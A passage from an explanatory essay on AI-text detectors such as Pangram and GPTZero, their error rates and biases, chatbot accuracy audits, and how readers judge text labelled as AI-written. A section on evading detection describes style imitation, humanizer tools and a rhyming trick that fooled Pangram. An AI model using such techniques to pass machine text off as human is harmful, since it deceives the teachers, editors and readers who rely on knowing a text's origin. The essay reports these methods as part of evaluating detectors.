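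Pangram misses few whole texts by well-known models. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) cites a published false negative rate of 0.34% for Pangram 4, released in July 2026, down from 1.99% for version 3 on the same data. Nakajima and Mizuno found much higher rates for version 3.3.2 when they had 23 models reduce scientific abstracts to key points and then write the abstracts again from those points. Pangram classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model.

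Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to see why a new model can cause this. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%. Detectors generally failed when the new model's vocabulary differed most from that of the models they were trained on. Pangram has since retired version 3.3.2, so the 79.8% doesn't describe the current product, but the problem can recur whenever a new model is released. When Pangram launched version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

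Detection rates also depend on the kind of text. *SnapJudge* (2026) set Pangram 4 to a false positive rate of 0.1% and found that it caught 66% of machine-written mathematical proofs as plain text, or 88% when it could read the formatting code. On the non-English texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, it caught about 71%.

A flag from a good detector is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. With the detection rates Desai and colleagues found for Pangram on fully machine-written text, and a false positive rate of 0.01%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 9,700. A pass has a ratio of about 0.03, which is decent evidence of a human author. But if the possible machine author is Muse-Glimmer and the detector is Pangram version 3.3.2, the ratio for a pass is about 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way.

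### Evading detection

One way to try to evade a detector is to ask a chatbot to imitate a particular author. Epoch AI tested this with three models from 2026. When the researchers gave the models a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", Pangram caught the output in all 297 attempts. When they first showed the models five passages by one author and asked for something in the same style, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. For scientific writing, the detectors missed between 24% and 29%.

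"Humanizers" are programs that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran all their machine passages through one humanizer, StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed around half or more of the passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones. They tested no other humanizers, and StealthGPT's competitors have had a year to improve since.

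The news site Indicator tested Pangram for weaknesses and found that it often labelled machine text as human if the text rhymed or repeated itself. Using this trick, Indicator got 86% of 588 machine-written samples labelled human. Slightly reordering the words of a short passage could also reverse a verdict. The 86% is the success rate of an attack built around a known weakness, so it doesn't measure how often Pangram misses an ordinary essay. Indicator was "relatively impressed" by how well the tool held up, though a student who knows the trick can still use it.

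Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, argues that detectors mostly catch people who use AI casually, while those who set out to deceive keep rewriting their text until it passes.

### Bias against groups of writers

The best-known criticism of detectors, that they discriminate against people writing in a second language, comes from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. According to Pangram's summary, the detectors unanimously flagged one in five essays by non-native writers, and nearly all the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The proposed explanation was that people with a smaller English vocabulary write more predictable sentences, which have lower perplexity.

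That was a serious finding about the detectors of 2023, and people still cite it against those of 2026. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) looked for the same bias in 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. The paper found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive graduate program presumably write better English than most learners, and with so few false positives a small gap could go unnoticed, though one as large as in 2023 could not. Counting "mixed" verdicts as flags made false positives much more common, so an institution that does this can still bring back part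 of the old problem.

The evidence is thinner for autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text by GPT-2. Nakajima and Mizuno found that it misses more than two-thirds of the rewrites by each model they tried. That makes it unsuitable for checking essays today, and we can't infer from its small bias whether GPTZero or Pangram has one. Predictability doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the posts from autism forums had slightly higher perplexity.

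Detectors can also miss machine-written text more often in some fields than in others. Pangram 3.3.2 labeled 45% of the machine-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences as human, compared with 27% in the social sciences. Two researchers who break the same rule may therefore face quite different risks of being caught, depending on their field.

### The share of flags that are wrong

The false positive rate is the chance that a detector will flag a human-written text. Someone looking at a flagged essay wants to know the chance that a person wrote it, which also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-made texts among all the texts checked.

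Suppose a university scans 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 2%, and the detector catches 90% of those. That makes 180 correct flags out of 200 AI-written essays. The other 9,800 essays are by students. If the false positive rate is 1%, the detector wrongly flags 98 of them, so 98 of the 278 flags, or 35%, fall on innocent students. In general,

share of flags that are wrong = F × (1 − B) / (F × (1 − B) + C × B),

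where F is the false positive rate, B the base rate and C the share of AI-written essays caught. The table repeats the calculation with a better detector and with more AI-written essays.

| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 200 (2%) | 0.01% | 180 | about 1 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 4.3% |
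| 2,000 (20%) | 0.01% | 1,800 | about 0.8 | 0.04% |

A flag from the same detector can deserve much more trust in a class where many students use AI than in one where almost nobody does. Using a better detector matters more, though, because at a false positive rate of 0.01%, flags are nearly always right in both classes.

People often confuse the chance that a human-written text will be flagged with the chance that a flagged text is human-written. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a veryfineprint piece by someone who runs a romance book community, takes Pangram's false positive rate to mean that a flagged text has only a one in ten thousand chance of being human-written. In a pile of essays where AI wrote 2%, the chance is about one in 185. The claim would be right only if AI had written slightly more than half of the pile.

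Even a tiny error rate adds up when people scan everything. Requarth quotes a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. If a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work over four years and a teacher scans each one, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 means that 5% to 10% of students will be falsely flagged at least once. The calculation assumes that errors are random. If they fall mostly on students with an unusual style, fewer students will be falsely flagged, but those students will be flagged more often, and a teacher may mistake the repeated flags for proof.

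Using more detectors can increase false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and counted an abstract as flagged if at least one detector identified it as machine-written. This rule flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A teacher who tries one tool after another until one flags the text is doing much the same thing.

### What a correct flag leaves open

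Even when a detector correctly flags AI wording, the ideas may be a person's. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation. A person may work out an argument and have a chatbot write it up, or take a chatbot's argument and put it in their own words. A detector of AI prose should flag the first text and pass the second, although the person did more of the thinking in the first. Some software now tries to judge the source of the ideas as well. Claude Fable 5.2 identified it correctly in 97% of a sample of 860 documents, but most detectors in use report only on the prose.

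A detector's verdict may settle little, as an episode at the *Wall Street Journal* shows. Researchers at the University of Maryland used Pangram to scan 186,000 American newspaper articles and found AI text in more than 9% of them, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. The flagged articles included three *Journal* opinion pieces. James Taranto, an editor at the paper, ran the three through Pangram's website and got different results, which Requarth quotes. The piece that the researchers' database listed as "AI" came back as 44% AI. Of the two listed as "mixed", one came back as fully human and the other as fully AI. Taranto concluded that the inconsistency discredited any accusation based on Pangram.

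The writers' own accounts fit the second scan better than the first. The writer whose piece was rated "fully human" reported checking grammar with ChatGPT without pasting anything back. The writer whose piece was rated "fully AI" admitted to sometimes pasting in AI-edited text. Only the writer whose piece was rated 44% denied using AI at all. Between versions, Pangram has changed its labels and how it divides longer documents, so the two scans may have used different software. If so, the reruns are weaker evidence of random error than Taranto thought, but they also show that a verdict means little without the software version and date.

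The study's lead author, Jenna Russell, replied that the researchers report trends and "do not accuse anyone of using AI". Reporting trends is a reasonable use of a detector, but it is hard to reconcile with a public database that labels each article. Requarth had used the reruns to argue against judging individual writers with a detector. After a public argument with Pangram's chief executive and conversations with independent computer scientists, Requarth conceded that the tool is quite accurate on fully machine-written text. Requarth now objects mainly to its use on messier real cases and to the public shaming of writers.

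An AI-polished paragraph could comply with one institution's rule and break another's. The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied banned generative AI from applications altogether, while NeurIPS let authors use it for copy-editing. In a NeurIPS test with ten texts, Pangram did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing by a chatbot, so an application that it doesn't flag could still have broken the master's program's ban.

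The texts used to train a classifier are labelled by who wrote them, but not by whether they are correct. If a machine-written leaflet gave the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 8 g, changing it to 4 g would remove a dangerous error but would probably leave the detector score almost unchanged.

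## Whether machine origin is a reason to doubt a text

A reader who is certain that a machine wrote a text still has to find out whether it is likely to be wrong. Several organisations have measured how often chatbots' answers are wrong, but they have rarely graded human answers to the same questions. This makes their figures hard to use here, because whether machine origin is a reason for doubt depends on the difference between the two error rates.

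### News answers

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant issue in 45% of them. That figure includes answers marked down for poor sourcing, missing context or confusing opinion with fact, so it isn't a rate of factual errors. About a fifth of all the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

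Roughly four in five answers had no major inaccuracy, so even in 2025 it was false that a machine-made news answer was probably inaccurate. A serious error in one answer out of five is still far too many for a news source. The results also varied by product and date. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three products had them in less than 25% of theirs. Among the answers that BBC journalists graded, the share with a significant issue had fallen from 51% in an earlier test to 37%.

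Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search in February 2026. Every day for two weeks, they turned that day's BBC stories, in six languages, into multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the 2,100 questions right, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69%. But when the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average.

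In more than 70% of the errors, the chatbot had either found nothing relevant or answered from a different page on the same topic. Suzgun and a co-author describe one case in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. The researchers counted this as an error, although the chatbot had reported its source correctly.

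Accuracy fell sharply when the question contained a mistake. The researchers changed one detail in some questions about American and Canadian news, such as who had said something, and put them to four of the better chatbots. These had scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. GPT-5 was close to anti-reliable, in Klement's sense, on the altered questions, so knowing that it had written an answer would have been a good reason to expect the answer to be wrong. But a reader usually can't see what the writer asked the chatbot.

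The American broadcaster NPR ran one of the few tests that include a comparison. Its reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Four search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%. The comparison favored the search engines, because a page of results passed if it had even one relevant link that did not repeat the false story uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. A reader who avoided everything machine-made would therefore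 have skipped the less reliable summaries, but would also have given up chatbots for search engines, which failed more often.

Other audits report much higher failure rates, partly because they count more things as failures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is unhelpful but not a false statement.

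Knowing what kinds of errors chatbots make is often more useful than knowing how often they make them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checkers Full Fact put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots repeatedly presented old figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a text can therefore start by checking the dates and scope of its claims.

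### Summaries and citations

Chatbots also tend to overstate how widely findings apply when they summarise research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A typical error is turning "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. This is some of the best evidence for treating machine origin as a reason to doubt a text, because it includes the human comparison that most audits lack. But those models are now old, and an overgeneralised claim can still be true.

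Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked the AI summaries above Google's search results claim by claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the cited pages did not support nearly one claim in nine. If such claims occur independently, a summary that makes six claims has a 1 − (8/9)⁶ ≈ 51% chance of containing at least one, so a low failure rate per claim can produce a high one per summary. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false. NPR reports that only a small fraction of these were fabrications and that the rest lacked citations. Checking individual claims can also miss omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes an audit in which the vast majority of Google's AI summaries on baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards.

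Fabricated citations are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that, in experiments between 2023 and 2025, models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they gave. The rate in actual papers is far lower. Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to known works. Some references had always failed to match because of typing or indexing errors, so they measured the increase in the unmatched share since chatbots became common. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the PubMed Central archive of journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for social science and law.

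Papers whose abstracts looked more machine-written had more fake references. This supports the heuristic for the kind of text people use it on, which an author has at least had the chance to edit. But the rates are low, and even in papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected, the increase was only 2.2% of references. Machine-sounding prose is therefore a reason to look up a paper's references, but it is only weak evidence that they are fake.

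Peer review misses many fake references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. The published versions kept 85.3% of those references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. The data come from GPTZero, which makes the tool that flagged the citations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise from 3 fabricated references to 17 in one year at a computing education conference.

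Audits of machine error can be badly wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be found. Ten months later, İlter (2026) withdrew the figure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The software had garbled many references while reading them from PDF files, and none of the "phantoms" that İlter could trace to the original bibliographies was fabricated. A new check of the papers' source files found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers. Zhao and colleagues instead found a few bad references scattered across many papers. Their evidence is better on this point, since 50 papers on one subject can't show how fabrications are distributed across science.

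### Polished prose as a sign of good research

Before chatbots, careful prose was some evidence of careful work, because it took time and a good grasp of the subject. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still is. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 and estimated which authors had used AI from the vocabulary of their abstracts. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

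More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication when a paper showed no signs of AI, and a lower chance when it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often hides weak research.

Another possible explanation is that reviewers dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot. The reversal also appeared for promotional language and for present participial clauses, which models overuse. If reviewers marked papers down for these habits, publication rates would show the same pattern even if the research were equally good. Complexity may also indicate how much of the paper the model wrote. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, that their method misses authors who heavily edit AI text, and that their data predate newer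 reasoning models.

Even so, the result is bad news for readers who trust polish, since in AI-assisted papers it no longer went with success. If the reversal holds up, the most elaborate of these papers are also somewhat less likely to be good than the plain ones, which is a modest point in favour of the heuristic. But the study measured publication and reviewers' scores, and a correct paper can fail on both because its result is unimportant. (The section on unconfirmed suspicion looks at the quality of essays since ChatGPT.)

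### The Jacobian conjecture

A July 2026 result on the Jacobian conjecture is very different from a fabricated citation. A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns several others, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, which dates from 1939, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two inputs can have the same output.

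On July 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew for the question and an AI system, Claude Fable, for work that led to the map. With the variables renamed, it is

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
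y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that F sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). School algebra is enough to check two of them. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term is zero except the first z, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so the three outputs are

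- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The determinant takes longer to compute by hand, but computer algebra software can do it. Ramos and colleagues also verified the whole argument in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. They wrote the proof with AI help, which doesn't affect whether Isabelle accepts it.

Style did not indicate accuracy here. A Claude model had helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge's announcement of it was very casual, as the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* shows, and few readers would have taken it for a chatbot's work. A couple of days later, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied in tidy prose that nobody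 had found one and asked for a source, presumably because its training data predated the discovery.

One famous success does not show how often machine-made mathematics is right. This example is also unusual because anyone can verify the map quickly, although Tao points out that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. By contrast, a chatbot can produce most essays and reports in a minute, but a reader may need hours to check one.

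### What origin adds after a check

One piece of evidence *screens off* another when, once the first is known, the second adds nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains the idea with a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If all anyone has is their word, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But suppose that both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out. The geologist now has a minor advantage at most. Yudkowsky's reasoning is that the truth of a claim affects what arguments are available for it, and those arguments affect what experts believe. For someone who already knows the argument,

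P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

The same reasoning applies to machine origin. Who wrote a note about paracetamol affects which number ends up in it, but the safe limit is the same whoever wrote the note. If a reader has fully checked the facts and reasoning, then

P(accurate | full check, machine) = P(accurate | full check).

Real checks sometimes miss errors, so origin keeps some value. How much depends on the check. For a claim that has passed one,

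P(accurate | pass, origin) = A × P(pass | accurate) / (A × P(pass | accurate) + (1 − A) × P(pass | inaccurate)),

where A is the share of claims from that origin that are accurate. Suppose that 90% of human claims about doses are accurate and 60% of machine claims. A quick read for plausibility passes 99% of accurate claims and 50% of inaccurate ones. Looking up the dose in a reference book passes 99% of accurate claims and only 1% of inaccurate ones, where the reader misreads the page.

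| | Human claim is accurate | Machine claim is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 90% | 60% |
| After passing a quick read | 94.7% | 74.8% |
| After passing a look-up | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The gap between human and machine claims shrinks from 30 percentage points to 20 after the quick read, and to about half a point after the look-up. So a reader still has good reason to care who wrote a text after only skimming it, but almost none after looking up the claim.

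In terms of the formula, the people in midtermist12's thread who wanted a stricter standard for AI text think that inaccurate machine claims pass checks more often than inaccurate human ones. Some evidence supports this. Nine of İlter's 13 fabricated references mixed details of real works with invented ones, and two of those nine gave the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they distorted. A reader who followed the identifier would have found a real paper and might have stopped there. If inaccurate machine claims pass a look-up 5% of the time, the machine figure in the last row falls from 99.3% to 96.7%. The people in the thread were right that such faults need a better check, but comparing the authors and title as well would have exposed these two references.

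Yudkowsky adds two qualifications. The reader has to be able to follow the argument, because otherwise it only sounds impressive. Good authorities are also more likely to know about counterevidence, so their authority still carries some weight after the reader has heard the evidence they considered. Chatbot answers have a similar weakness when they leave out a safeguard or an exception. Every sentence in a medical answer can be accurate when checked while the answer as a whole is unsafe, so in such cases machine origin still gives a reader some reason to ask what is missing.

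### The cost of checking

Defenders of the habit can accept all this and still reply that nobody has time to check everything. Suppose a text takes an hour to read and a good one is worth five hours to the reader. Reading a text with a 30% chance of being good gains 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 hours on average, while reading one with a 10% chance loses half an hour. The break-even point is 20%, so if machine style lowers the chance from 30% to 10%, the reader should skip the text, even though it may be good. The NeurIPS chairs made a version of this argument about reviewers' time.

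AI makes the problem worse because text now takes less effort to produce, while readers have no more time to read it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who started using AI posted between 36% and 60% more papers than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive.

However, a reader can start a text and stop if it is bad. Someone who can recognise a bad text after six minutes loses only 0.1 hours on it. If a good text gains the reader four hours, starting a text with a 10% chance of being good gains 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.31 hours on average. A reader can also spend two minutes checking one claim or citation before deciding whether to read the text.

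To compare that check with the style test, suppose a reader has 100 texts, half of them machine-made, and that 30% of the human texts and 10% of the machine texts are good. The check passes 95% of good texts and 30% of bad ones. For the style test, the table uses suspicion rates from Russell and colleagues' study, in which inexperienced readers suspected 57% of machine texts and 52% of human ones, while frequent chatbot users suspected 93% and about 3.5%. The table assumes that readers are equally likely to suspect good and bad texts. Its last column adds 100 more machine texts, only two of them good.

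| Policy | Hours gained, 100 texts | Hours gained, 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 0 | −90 |
| Skip what an inexperienced reader suspects | 1 | −37 |
| Skip what a frequent chatbot user suspects | 22 | 16 |
| Skip every machine text, without a single mistake | 25 | 25 |
| Check every text, read those that pass | 49 | 24 |
| Skip what an inexperienced reader suspects, check the rest | 23 | 12 |
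| Skip what a frequent chatbot user suspects, check the rest | 44 | 42 |

With 100 texts, the check gains almost twice as much as a perfect origin test, which discards five good machine texts and keeps 35 bad human ones. The check would still do better if it caught only about 40% of bad texts. The check also makes the machine texts worth reading, since 26% of those that pass are good.

The last column gives the strongest case for judging texts by whether they seem machine-made. When most of the texts are machine-made junk, checking every one takes longer and lets more bad ones through, and a skilled reader does best to screen by style before checking. But an inexperienced reader who screens by style first gains half as much as one who checks everything.

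The result also depends on what the reader checks. If a paper has 40 references and two are fabricated, looking up one at random finds a fake 5% of the time. If the check caught only 5% of bad texts, the reader with 100 texts would lose three hours instead of gaining 49. Checking a specific, surprising claim that the rest of the argument depends on is better. A citation check is also little help in identifying a text that is merely dull or badly argued.

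Abu-Fadel's article about the NPR test is a useful example because the site that published it discloses that it drafts such posts with AI and that editors then revise them. The article's totals of 180 answers and 120 searches fit NPR's account of 30 questions for six chatbots and four search engines. But according to the article, NPR sent the questions to the chatbots, whereas NPR explains in its methodology that NewsGuard did. Either the AI or an editor may have made the mistake. It doesn't affect the failure rates, and a reader couldn't have told from the style or the disclosure which of these details was wrong.

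### Effort, sincerity, credit and accountability

People also care about origin for reasons other than accuracy, such as effort. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, asks in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" That is a fair question from a subscriber who pays for someone's time and attention. Effort matters even more in homework, which is meant to give the student practice, so a chatbot's essay defeats the purpose even if every sentence is true. But people put years of effort into mistaken theories, and a chatbot can give the correct dose of paracetamol in a second, so effort doesn't show whether a text is accurate.

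Sincerity matters in an apology, a love letter or a note of condolence. The recipient wants to know that the sender thought about them, and may reasonably be hurt to learn that the sender typed one line into a chatbot, even though the sender may still mean every word. Machine origin does make claims about authorship false, such as "I wrote this myself".

Grades, jobs and prizes are supposed to reward what a person can do, so credit matters when people compete for them. An examiner may therefore fail a correct answer that a machine produced. But disagreement over credit doesn't affect whether a result is correct. The determinant in the Jacobian counterexample would still be −2 if Alpöge, Mathew and Anthropic disagreed about how much credit each of them deserves.

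Of these, accountability is the most closely related to accuracy. A pharmacist who could lose a licence over a wrong dose has a strong reason to check it, so a text that nobody answers for deserves more checking. But a person can answer for a chatbot's draft, and many human-written forum posts are anonymous. Chris Best, a co-founder of the newsletter platform Substack, defended its partnership with Pangram as a way to protect trust in authorship, and he included writers who use AI thoughtfully "to produce work they believe in" among those worth protecting.

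A name on a text gives readers someone to ask. İlter began the re-examination because a reader asked how the 17% fitted the paper's other figures, and then published a list of what had gone wrong. Claude helped prepare the verdicts on individual references in the corrected version, and İlter reviewed them. But a name doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the text, as the 53 NeurIPS papers with fabricated citations show.

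## What an AI label does to judgments of the same text

A reader who can't check a text has some reason to be more careful with it if a machine wrote it. To find out how readers respond to being told this, researchers give people the same text and randomly assign them to see it with an "AI-generated" label, a human name, or neither. Because the wording is identical and the groups are alike on average, any difference in ratings, called the label effect, must come from what readers believe about the author.

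This design can't show whether machine-made texts are worse. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that most such experiments keep the actual source constant, so they estimate the effect of the label, not of the source. It adds that a label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". That is true in the laboratory, where the experimenter assigns labels at random, though the participants don't know they are random. Outside the laboratory, a correct label is evidence to the extent that machine texts err more often than human ones. Whether a lower rating for a labelled text is a bias therefore depends on how much lower it is, and on whether it falls more for false claims than for true ones.

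### Perceived accuracy

In the first of two experiments in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), nearly 2,000 Americans rated the accuracy of 16 news headlines, half of them true. Half were the originals, and ChatGPT had written the other half from the same articles. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Labelling ChatGPT's versions "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which roughly cancelled that advantage.

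The researchers also falsely labelled some human-written headlines as AI-generated. This lowered combined ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group, which was about as much as the label lowered ratings of headlines that AI had written. Readers did not treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false", since labelling false headlines as false lowered the combined ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much.

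Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than other people. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a probability sample of 3,861 British adults, recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. They rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did. This drop is about 4% of the scale's range, similar to the one Altay and Gilardi found for labelled headlines.

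The label slightly reduced readers' trust in the article and their interest in learning more about basic income. It did not measurably change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. The estimated change in support was −0.022 points on a five-point scale, and the reported p-value implies that a fall of more than about 0.11 is unlikely.

Wang and colleagues also had half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. They expected this to strengthen the label's effect on accuracy ratings, but it weakened the effect by 0.16 points, from a drop of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation to roughly 0.08 with it. The survey ran in mid-2024, and 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Some of the penalty may have come from unease about something unfamiliar, in which case it could be smaller now. It could also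 have grown, since people have had two more years to get tired of chatbot prose.

### Persuasion

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured whether labels stop a text from changing people's minds. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. The researchers had GPT-4o write the messages in June 2024 and corrected the factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

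Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate participants judged the text to be or how willing they were to share it. Among those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so participants hadn't simply ignored or disbelieved the labels.

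Despite this null result, the confidence intervals leave room for some effect. The AI label could have reduced the shift by up to 1.73 points compared with no label, about a fifth of the whole effect, and by up to 2.89 points compared with the human label, about 30%. Among older participants, AI-labelled messages did produce a smaller shift than human-labelled ones, by 3.13 points. The comparison with no label is also a slightly weak test of the label, because 31% of the people in that group had guessed that AI wrote the message.

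Labels have reduced persuasion in other experiments. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and fell further when they thought they were talking to a person.

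Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people had firm views, and their messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement. They suggest that such messages may persuade readers regardless of who they think wrote them, and that labels might matter more for personal or emotional appeals. The results give little support to the hope that AI labels will protect the public from machine-written propaganda, because readers can see a label, believe it and still be persuaded.

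### Telling true from false

A label makes readers better judges of a text only if it lowers their belief in false claims more than their belief in true ones. Their ability to tell the two apart can be written as

discernment = average credibility of true claims − average credibility of false claims.

Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered accuracy ratings by a similar amount for true and false headlines, so discernment, the gap between the two, stayed roughly the same. When they put the label on headlines written by people, ratings tended to drop more for the true ones. Even without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, a gap about six times as large as the label's effect on accuracy ratings.

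An experiment in China in spring 2024 found that an AI label could make people much worse at telling true posts from false ones. Its 433 participants rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote four correct posts from fact-checkers' articles and four false ones from the rumours those articles debunked. Some posts, chosen at random, carried a red notice warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

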